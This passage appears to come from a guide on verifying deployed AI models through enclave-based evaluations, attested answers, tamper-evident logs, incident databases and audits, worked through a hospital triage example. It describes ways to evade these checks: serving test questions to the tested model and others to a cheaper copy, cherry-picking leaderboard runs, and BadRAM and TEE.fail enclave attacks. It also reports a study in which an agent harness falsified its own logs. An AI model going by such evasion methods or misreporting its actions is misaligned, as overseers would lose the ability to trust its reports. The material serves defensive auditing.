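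| Large training run | Everything, including code | Accounting for chip-hours, with slow links or power meters | Inspections and equipment, with limits on some legitimate uses | Everything except the approximate size of the run |

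## Tying test results to the model that people use

Checks on training cover only the steps that produce the model's weights. The health service that buys the triage model also needs to know whether the developer ran the test on this model and whether the nurses are now using the same model. Either could be false even if every training record is sound.

### How the score and the service come apart

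After a model is tested, its developer can save money by serving a quantised copy or a smaller model from the same family instead. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to hide this. The developer can send a random subset of queries to the cheaper model. It can also recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the tested model, and everything else with the cheaper one. Some substitutions aren't meant to deceive, as when a company moves users to another version because its servers are busy.

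Changing the system prompt can also make a test score out of date. Suppose the triage model was tested with a system prompt instructing it to choose the more urgent category when in doubt. If the developer later deletes that instruction because waiting rooms are filling up, the test score no longer applies, even though the hash of the weights still matches.

A real score can still mislead. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the company was Meta, in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

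Test questions can leak even without bad intent. Evaluators who test a commercial model over a network send their questions to its owner in plain text, and the questions may end up in later training data. Trask and colleagues read a 2024 study as showing strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Google now uses hardware to prevent these leaks, though it does not think the older safeguards failed. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that contracts and promises not to log queries have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. But an evaluator who relies on a contract cannot check whether the company kept to it.

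### Testing secret weights with secret questions

The developer wants to protect its weights and the evaluator wants to protect its questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. Both sides can protect their secrets by sending them to a secure enclave, a machine that neither can look into. Trask and colleagues set out a seven-step procedure, which would work like this for the triage model.

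1. The developer and the health service's auditor agree on what to test.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and sends a fresh random number, which the reply must include so that nobody can pass off an old one. Each side compares the hashes of the enclave's software with the hashes it expects.
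4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions, such as a fake model and some invented patients.
5. The developer uploads the weights and the program that runs them. The auditor uploads 500 test cases and the scoring program. The uploads travel over encrypted channels that end inside the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side or sides they chose, and shuts down.

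The best way to do the third step is to publish the software's source code and build it in a way that gives the same file every time, so that anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes. One honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a swap.

The sixth step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets too. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software for this procedure, lets each side black out passages of the code. A tool then checks that the hidden passages call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, a hidden line may multiply two tables of numbers but may not open a network connection.

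### Trials from 2024 to 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes with everybody on one call. Moving files and computing took only 71 seconds, and the rest was spent writing, reviewing and approving the test.

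In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge built a fuller system, with an enclave designed to publish its attested results in a transparency log. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, the same size as the triage model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave worked only on a CPU, so they used a 4-bit copy of the model to save memory. The GPU in the last column ran the 16-bit original.

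| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The work cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times compares the plain processor with the GPU. Using the enclave made the work 2.2 times as expensive as on the plain processor, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest of the gap.

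Even that is affordable for a single test. If each of the 500 triage cases has 500 tokens, the test would take about 38 hours and cost about $14.50 in the enclave, compared with 21 minutes and 30 cents on the GPU. The enclave would be far too slow to answer nurses all day.

The accuracy figures are more worrying than the costs. The compressed copy scored 7.5 points lower than the original on 500 questions, which is more than chance would explain, though the two also differed in how much text they could take in. Schnabl and colleagues' design lets a developer test a compressed copy, prove that it came from the full model, and offer its score as a valid approximation of the full model's. With a gap this large, the health service should reject that substitute and insist that the tested file be the one in use.

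The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing research group, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the company's cheaper commercial models. It used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

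The pilot produced no public score. According to MINT Research, AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself, then gave Google a confidential report. The enclave's evidence therefore covers how the model produced its answers but not the grades AVERI gave them. The participants published no measurement of the overhead, and the "less than 5%" figure in Trask and colleagues' report comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. Trask and colleagues say the main burden is now legal agreements and code review, which fits the 2024 timings.

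Trask and colleagues acknowledge several shortcomings in the pilot. Google did not have time to rewrite its program to use only open-source components, so nobody could inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but it had to trust Google in part for assurance that Google had not seen the questions. The pilot is therefore good evidence that two organisations will entrust real secrets to this procedure, but weaker evidence that the procedure would stop a model owner determined to cheat.

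The pilot's model fitted on one GPU, as the triage model would, with 16 billion bytes of weights compared with the H100's 80 billion bytes of memory. The largest models need many linked GPUs, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the GPUs could leak information about the model. Meanwhile, NIST is using OpenMined's software for evaluations that it expects will inform voluntary standards.

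### What a score of 92% shows

Suppose the auditor runs the triage test in an enclave and the model gets 460 of the 500 cases right, or 92%. If the cases are a random sample of the patients the model will meet, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 500) = 0.024

or 2.4 points. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89.6% to 94.4%. If the contract requires 90%, this test doesn't settle whether the model meets it, and a flawless attestation can't change that. To get the margin down to one point, the auditor would need about 2,830 cases.

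The margin of error is much wider for the most seriously ill patients. If 20 of the 500 had heart attacks and the model recognised 18 of them, its true recognition rate for heart attacks could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The overall score also counts all 40 mistakes equally, even though telling a stroke patient to wait may be fatal and moving someone with a sprained ankle to the front of the queue is only a nuisance. It is up to the health service and its doctors to judge whether the test was large enough and measured the right thing.

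The same arithmetic shows how much a developer can gain by choosing among runs. If 27 versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 92% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 94.4% on average, purely by luck. The real gain would be smaller because versions of one model share many errors. A secret test is a good defence because the developer can't practise on questions it has never seen. The auditor controls the number of attempts and should publish that number with the score.

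### Attested answers

The 2026 procedure ends when the result comes out, so it doesn't establish whether Google's customers get the weights that were tested. One way to find out, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, is to run the model in an enclave during both the test and normal use, and check that the code and weights are the same.

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to do this. The enclave that serves users fetches the test's attestation from a transparency log, hashes the model the developer loads into it, and stops if that hash differs from the one in the attestation. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the test score. The hospital's software could check the statement automatically, and a harmed patient could later use it to show which model gave the advice.

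The check must cover more than the weights, or the developer could still delete the line about doubtful cases. Microsoft already sells such a service. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, and users can verify it. Anthropic has published a design for a similar service in its *Confidential Inference Paper*.

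On recent GPUs, the enclave slows the model only a little. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 with and without the enclave. With 64 requests at once, the enclave reduced output by 2.9%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%, and the first word of the answer took 9% longer to arrive. Getting the provider to agree to all this is harder, so a buyer should put it in the contract.

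### Proofs of single answers

Zero-knowledge proofs can tie an answer to a committed model without an enclave, but they are still very slow to produce for language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. Another takes 803 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. The more recent proofs by Liang and colleagues look much faster, though their timings cover only the main operations.

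A nurse can't wait 44 minutes for a proof, but the developer can produce it after the model answers. If the triage model answers with a single token, such as a category from 1 to 5, the developer could log every answer and later prove 20 a month that the auditor picks at random. At 44 minutes each, this would take about 15 hours a month. The sampling arithmetic for training applies here too, so 20 proofs would probably catch a developer who had substituted a quarter of the answers, but probably not one who had substituted 1%.

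### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A checker who has the weights can't rely on repeating a query and comparing the answers, because rounding differs between machines. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several commercial services with randomness switched off, and the services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the model.

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far apart the answers are instead. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The program adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total:

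total = score + temperature × noise

The temperature sets how random the answers are. The noise comes from a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce it. Suppose "urgent" scores 5.0 and "routine" 4.6, the noise is 0.3 and 0.5, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.3 and 5.1, so the model should answer "urgent". If the provider's answer was "routine", the gap is 0.2, which could be a rounding difference. A different model produces more and larger gaps, which add up over many tokens.

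With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected a 4-bit copy within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen bad batch a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one.) The provider does no extra work, and the checker can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the model wrote it. Small changes are harder to detect. When honest providers used different types of GPU, the method had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one model.

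This check also finds faults that an enclave would miss. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug, undetected for weeks, had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. An enclave would have correctly attested that the approved program was running, because the bug was part of that program. The service's outputs would very quickly have differed from those of a trusted copy without the bug.

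The method needs the model's weights, so it suits open models or audits by someone the developer trusts. For the triage model, an auditor could later rerun a random sample of the nurses' real queries. The developer could not know in advance which queries would be checked, so it could not answer only those honestly. The auditor would need permission to see those patients' details.

### When the checker has only the answers

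Most customers have neither the weights nor the seed, so they have little way to check which model they are using. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised copy, and the programs were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. The same technique had been about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. It may name its maker but can rarely state its own size correctly, and a system prompt can instruct it to claim another identity.

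As the triage arithmetic suggests, benchmarks fail because small differences in score take many questions to detect. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit quantised copy scored 77.8%, a difference far too small for a 500-question test to show. A statistical comparison of many answers did better on large models, but it performed no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy.

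Newer tests require less from the checker. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes one that needs only a single query per prompt and uses ordinary questions, so the provider can't easily spot it. The checker still needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a problem that better statistics may not solve. Honest providers choose their own temperature and default system prompt, usually without documenting them, and the resulting differences can look like substitution. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also concludes that methods based only on outputs or style often perform poorly against realistic cheating. A buyer can make these tests much more useful by fixing the settings in the contract.

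| Way to check the served model | What the checker needs | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested answers | A provider that uses enclaves | 3% less output when busy, 15% less for a single request (2025) | Any change to a hashed file shows |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights | 44 minutes per token at 7 billion parameters (2025); 131 seconds per 512-token text at 13 billion, main operations only (2026) | Almost certain for each answer proved |
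| Comparison with a trusted copy | The weights, and the seed if answers are random | One fast pass over each sampled answer (2025) | AUC above 0.999 for a 4-bit copy after 300 tokens |
| Text classifier | Many sample answers from each model | 10,000 training samples per model version (2025) | About 50% accuracy for quantised copies |

### Where enclaves fail

Attested tests and attested answers are the most practical of these methods, but they depend on the chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives its signing key from them. Anyone who extracts that key can sign an attestation for a test that never ran. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed source, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. This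 is reassuring for most commercial buyers. But Baker and colleagues, who consider verification between rival governments, list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with relying on chips.

Research published in 2025 showed that collusion isn't always necessary. BadRAM, an attack that Schnabl and colleagues cite, tampers with a memory module so that the processor mistakes one area of memory for another. Later that year, other academic teams placed a small device between the processor and its memory to read or alter the data passing between them. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, used about $1,000 of equipment to recover signing keys from recent chips. All of these attacks require physical access to the machine.

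AMD issued a firmware update against BadRAM. Intel and AMD responded to the later attacks by saying that these products are not meant to stop an attacker with physical access to the memory. That limit is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers, but it is a serious problem for checking AI developers, because the developer being checked may own the data centre. The triage developer runs the model on its own servers, and in the 2026 pilot Google owned both the model and the data centre.

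Enclaves still protect well against network intruders, cloud staff who have no access to the hardware, and honest mistakes such as deploying the wrong version. The health service can strengthen that protection by requiring the enclave to run at a cloud company with no stake in the model, and by rejecting attestations from chips with outdated firmware. It could also repeat the test on another manufacturer's chips, so that a forger would have to break both, although Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking either one would be enough to steal the weights or the questions. Rerunning a sample of answers on a trusted copy of the model avoids that trade-off if the auditor already holds the weights, and it would expose a substituted model even if someone had forged the attestation.

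## Keeping usable records after release

An auditor can rerun a sample of the nurses' real queries only if somebody kept those queries and the settings that produced the answers. A patient who complains months after a decision depends on the same records. Keeping them costs very little, but it is harder to decide how much of each patient's information to keep and who may read it.

### What one entry should contain

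This is an invented log entry for one request to the triage model.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and time | 48,117; 9 March 2027, 14:05:09 | Finding the entry and spotting gaps in the numbering |
| Model version | Hash of the weights | Confirming that the tested model answered |
| Configuration | Hash of the system prompt, temperature, random seed, software version | Rerunning the request |
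| Input | The patient's details, or their fingerprint | Finding out what the model had to go on |
| Output | Category 4, can wait | Comparing the advice with what happened to the patient |
| Tool calls | Looked up earlier visits; found two | Tracing errors that came from another system |
| Human override | Nurse changed it to category 2 after 40 seconds | Counting disagreements, and approvals too quick to mean anything |
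| Safety events | None (a filter or a timeout would appear here) | Noticing failures that never reached a patient |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar entry for systems that act on their own. The entry separates what the model proposed, what the software then did and what changed as a result, since a fault can arise between any two of these. It leaves out the model's written reasoning because that may contain private material and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. This is a real loss, because in Google's accidental training run, only a comparison of the model's reasoning with its actions revealed the unmentioned shortcuts.

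### Seven gigabytes of patients' details

Suppose the nurses send 10,000 requests a day and each entry takes up 4 kilobytes.

10,000 × 4 kilobytes = 40 megabytes a day

40 megabytes × 182 days = 7.3 gigabytes

Six months of complete records would fit on a cheap memory stick, and ten years would take about 146 gigabytes, so keeping records beyond the six months that EU law requires would cost little. Privacy may still be a reason to stop at six months, because the records would include the symptoms of everybody who came to the hospital. The developer can keep less, but each way of doing so limits what an investigator can find out.

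| What the developer keeps | Size over six months | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of every request | 7.3 gigabytes | Reconstructing any case | One breach exposes every patient |
| Fingerprints of input and output | 0.12 gigabytes | Confirming that a text somebody else kept is the original | Useless if nobody kept the text |
| Full text of a random 1% | 0.07 gigabytes | Estimating how often the model errs | Almost no individual complaint has a record |

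A 1% sample of 10,000 daily requests contains 100 requests, enough to estimate the overall error rate. But if a fault harms five patients, the sample has only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including any of them. If the developer keeps fingerprints, the triage category would be easy to guess from its hash, so the developer has to add a random number before hashing, as with a commitment.

A sensible arrangement for the triage model is for the hospital to keep the full text of the records with the patient's other notes, and for the developer to keep their fingerprints. The auditor draws a sample from the hospital. If either side later alters what it holds, the text and the fingerprints will no longer match.

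Encryption can also limit access. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets three keys. However, the software derives those keys from a single batch key, and a court that obtained it could read the whole batch. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the log can still be verified after a patient's details are deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that this kind of erasure may not satisfy data protection law everywhere.

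### Making a deletion visible

In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry 4 = H(contents of entry 4, hash of entry 3)

If someone deletes entry 3, entry 4 still contains a hash that matches nothing in the log. The developer could hide the deletion by recomputing entry 4 and everything after it, which would take moments on its own server. So someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash from the chain.

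Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. With an ordinary log, they detected none of the changes. With a hash chain, they detected edits and deletions at every position except the last entry, because no entry followed it to expose the change. Grouping every 100 entries under a Merkle root let them detect changes there too. To catch an operator who kept two conflicting versions of the log, they also had to publish the roots somewhere the operator could not alter.

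The test used a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, at a projected $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network. The triage log would cost about $42 for six months, with a new root about every 14 minutes. The developer can still rewrite the latest entries until the next root is published. The test used artificial data. A blockchain is worth the trouble mainly when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. The health service and the developer could instead agree to use a transparency log, or the developer could send each root to the hospital.

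### Events that nobody logged

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log after it was written, but it can't detect entries that were false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the program that runs tools for the model and records what happened. They made the harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness hashed the false record as it wrote it.

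A separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed all 28. In a later trial, with the rules fixed before the runs, comparing the two records caught 64 of 66 alterations. In 84 unaltered records, the comparison raised no false alarms about invented material. It reported omissions in 15 of them, and these were real, because SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had failed to record some of the model's tool calls. Reading the logs alone was less effective, and the best of three AI models that tried it noticed only about half of the alterations. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

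Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that if a company could leave a forbidden action out of its logs without changing any record that someone else keeps, no sound method can confirm from those logs that every action complied. This holds even if the logs are signed and hash-chained. Disproving the claim is much easier, because one well-documented violation is enough.

For the triage model, the hospital's software can write the second record, since every request passes through it. If it sent 10,000 requests on Tuesday and the developer's log contains 9,996, four are missing, and the hospital can identify them by their request numbers. The hospital can't count harmful errors this way, but it can estimate their number by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the nurses' notes list 40 harmful errors, the developer's log lists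 50, and 20 appear in both. The nurses caught 20 of the developer's 50, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all harmful errors, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 70 different errors, so about 30 appear in neither.

The estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an error more likely to appear on the other. Glaring errors tend to appear on both, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to agents' logs, so far only with synthetic data.

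### Who acted, and who allowed it

The triage model gives advice, and a nurse decides what to do with it. An agent, which is a program in which a language model chooses and uses tools over many steps, might send the ambulance itself. Its log then has to record which agent acted, for whom, and with what permission.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, is the most developed proposal. It gives each agent a unique identifier and a short-lived credential that proves the identifier belongs to it. When a user approves a request, a separate authorisation server issues a grant, and the token that the agent then presents to a tool names both the agent and the user. The language model must never have access to these credentials, because malicious text in a document could cause it to disclose them. Each log entry must include the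 agent, the user, the tool, the action requested, the decision and the time, along with any later withdrawal of permission.

Under the draft, clicking "approve" in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation unless it leads to a grant from the authorisation server. Zhao shows why with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent emails a document to a press address. Its log contains a user's click, and the mail server recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server has no record of a grant for the email. Provided the authorisation server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the firm lost an hour of that log while moving its files, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failing and leave open whether the email was approved.

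Zhao also finds that the draft's list of required fields leaves out details such as an email's recipient. An agent that dispatches ambulances could meet the requirement by recording that somebody authorised an ambulance, without recording the address it went to.

None of this is settled yet. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft under a new name, but an IETF draft creates no legal duty. In February NIST asked for advice on a project about agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked, among other things, how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outsiders for later. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards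 for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session on the next steps. Zhao lists an international standard on AI logging as a final draft and a European one as awaiting approval. A health service that buys an agent in 2027 will probably have to specify the log's fields itself.

### Marks on the output

AI-generated pictures and texts circulate without the logs kept about them. Developers can attach content credentials, a signed provenance record in a format such as C2PA, or build in a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise. Either can help to mark content as AI-generated, which the EU now requires. Credentials can hold far more detail than watermarks, but they are stored with the file rather than in the picture itself, so a screenshot does not include them.

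A watermark is harder to lose by accident, but editing weakens it. In one common design for text, the program secretly favours half of the possible tokens at each step. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 would be favoured, with a standard deviation of 7. A watermarked text with 140 would be nearly six standard deviations above that, which is very strong evidence of a watermark. Rewriting half of the words would bring the count down to about 120. A detector that accepted 120 as proof would wrongly flag about one human text in 430. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence about where a text came from. A triage category is far too short to carry a watermark at all.

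### When to check again

When a hash in the log entry changes, somebody should repeat the checks that depended on it.

| Change | Where it appears | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or compressed weights | Model hash | The full test, on fresh cases |
| New system prompt or temperature | Configuration | The full test, on fresh cases |
| New chips or serving software | Configuration | A comparison of sampled answers with a trusted copy |
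| New tool or data source | Tool calls | A test of the whole system, including what happens when the tool fails |
| New hospital or group of patients | The hospital's records | A local test before the nurses rely on the model |
| Nothing that the developer did | Overrides and patients' outcomes | Continuous monitoring, and a full test at fixed intervals |

The last row is there because a model's performance can decline even when the model stays the same. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes problems that tests before release tend to miss. The people a system serves or the conditions it runs in may change, as they would for the triage model in a flu epidemic. Users adapt to a system's answers. For example, nurses might learn which words produce a higher category. People also find unplanned uses for the system, and faults arise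 in the software around the model.

In Vadlamani and colleagues' statistical approach, the auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system has broken a stated requirement. Suppose nurses normally override 8% of the triage model's answers. With 10,000 requests a day, the 95% margin of error is about half a point, so a rise to 9% would stand out within a day. For a group of 100 patients a day, such as those with chest pain, reaching the same precision takes 100 days. Daily checks at the usual 95% level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing had changed, so the auditor has to set a threshold that accounts for repeated checks.

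The health service also needs to choose its requirement before it looks at the data. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms disproportionately affected Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every racial group. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and more data would not have settled which one to use.

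How long a check stays useful depends on what it covered. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect tests of a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. They expect reviews of logging and access controls to last longer, and reviews of who makes decisions to last longest. They estimate that major releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a yearly test would miss about two of every three major versions.

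### From a mistake to a public lesson

Suppose the triage model tells a stroke patient to wait, and the nurse agrees. The case has to pass through several stages before other hospitals can learn from it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages between a harm and a public database.

1. Detection: a doctor notices that the delay harmed the patient.
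2. Attribution: somebody connects the delay with the model and not just with a busy night.
3. Recording: the hospital saves the log entry before anyone deletes it.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who is willing to report it.
5. Capture: a database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

If 60% of cases got through each of the six stages, about 5% (0.6⁶) would reach the database. Others can learn from an entry only if someone then finds the cause and publishes enough detail to act on. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases contain mostly high-level information, while the detailed records stay with developers and deployers. Legally required reports may not make those details public either, because regulators in the EU, California and New York have no general duty to publish them.

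*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a better system in aviation, where American agencies collect near misses as well as accidents so that they can find a weakness before it kills anyone. The triage log already contains near misses, the cases where a nurse overrode a dangerous answer. The health service could review these cases every month instead of waiting for a patient to be harmed.

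### What the incident databases miss

The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs AIM. The AIID and AIM counts come from Mengesha and colleagues. The AIAAIC count is older and comes from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

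| | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 1,460 incidents (2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) | 905 incidents and controversies (May 2024) |
| Source | Volunteers' submissions, mostly news articles | Automated collection of news | Voluntary reports from anyone |
| Selection | Human editors | Language models | Not compared here |
| Main weakness | 123 named people sent in 84% of submissions | Articles more than four days apart can count as separate incidents | No incentive to report |

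The AIM's much larger total does not mean it covers six times as many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AIM returned 77 matches for 2025 and the AIID returned 12, but only three individual cases remained from the AIM's 77 after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

They also estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in the United States in 2025. This estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. It is also hard to compare with the number of database entries, since some entries describe thousands of conversations, and news reports concentrate on cases that ended in physical harm while the estimate counts conversations whatever their outcome. Even so, no plausible correction would bring 12 entries close to 4 million, so this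 kind of harm is better measured with surveys and companies' own data.

The gaps in incident databases are systematic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that the databases favour sudden and alarming events over slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. They also rely mostly on English-language sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that large companies are over-represented, so a small firm may have few entries only because it is little known. Public attention also distorts trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that interest in AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine stop making the news.

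The number of incidents can rise while the risk falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which users sought help with self-harm or suicidal thoughts rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%, although more people received a harmful answer. Incident counts alone would not show that fall, so the health service can help its readers by publishing the number of triage requests, about 1.8 million every six months, next to the number of incidents.

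## Commissioning an outside audit and judging its worth

The incident figures and the logs behind them still come from the health service and the developer, and both would like the figures to look good. In an outside audit, someone with no stake in the product examines the records, tests the system and reports the result. Audits can range from a few weeks of remote testing to years of inspections, so a buyer who hears that a model passed one should ask what the auditor examined and what they accepted without checking.

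*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a common way to answer both questions. It is written for companies that build the most capable models, and it acknowledges that companies that fine-tune or deploy someone else's model raise different problems. The triage developer may find the paper's prices far too high, but the order of work suits its case well enough.

1. Set the scope: the claims, systems and risks that the audit will cover.
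2. Choose the assurance level.
3. Agree in a contract what the auditor may see and whom the auditor may question.
4. Gather the evidence.
5. Test it against what people and machines really do.
6. Report the conclusion, along with everything the audit left out.
7. State when the conclusion expires.

### Deciding what to cover

The health service could start from the triage developer's five claims and drop any that it can already check, such as a score that comes with an attestation. It then has to decide how much of the company the audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one system and still give a false picture of the company's risks.

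Suppose the triage developer also sells an older version, with weaker safeguards, to a private clinic. An audit of the health service's version could be accurate and still not help the clinic's patients. The auditor might also test a copy whose filters differ from those on the live server. Safe components can also become unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help with it when other software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. And a company with a well-guarded public service may keep its model's weights on a poorly guarded internal machine, where someone could steal them and run the model without any safeguards.

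The health service probably can't afford to have all of this examined. It can at least require the auditor to list each exclusion with its reason, because a lack of time and a refusal by the company should worry a reader to different degrees.

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. They read the California and New York laws as covering information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partly, and the last group not at all. An audit of compliance with those laws would therefore not cover self-harm conversations, which are also largely missing from incident databases.

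### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and has to trust the company less. The costs and dates in the table are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
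| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system over a network, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to the inside of key systems, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
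| 3, high | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion, compromised chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware attestation, surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

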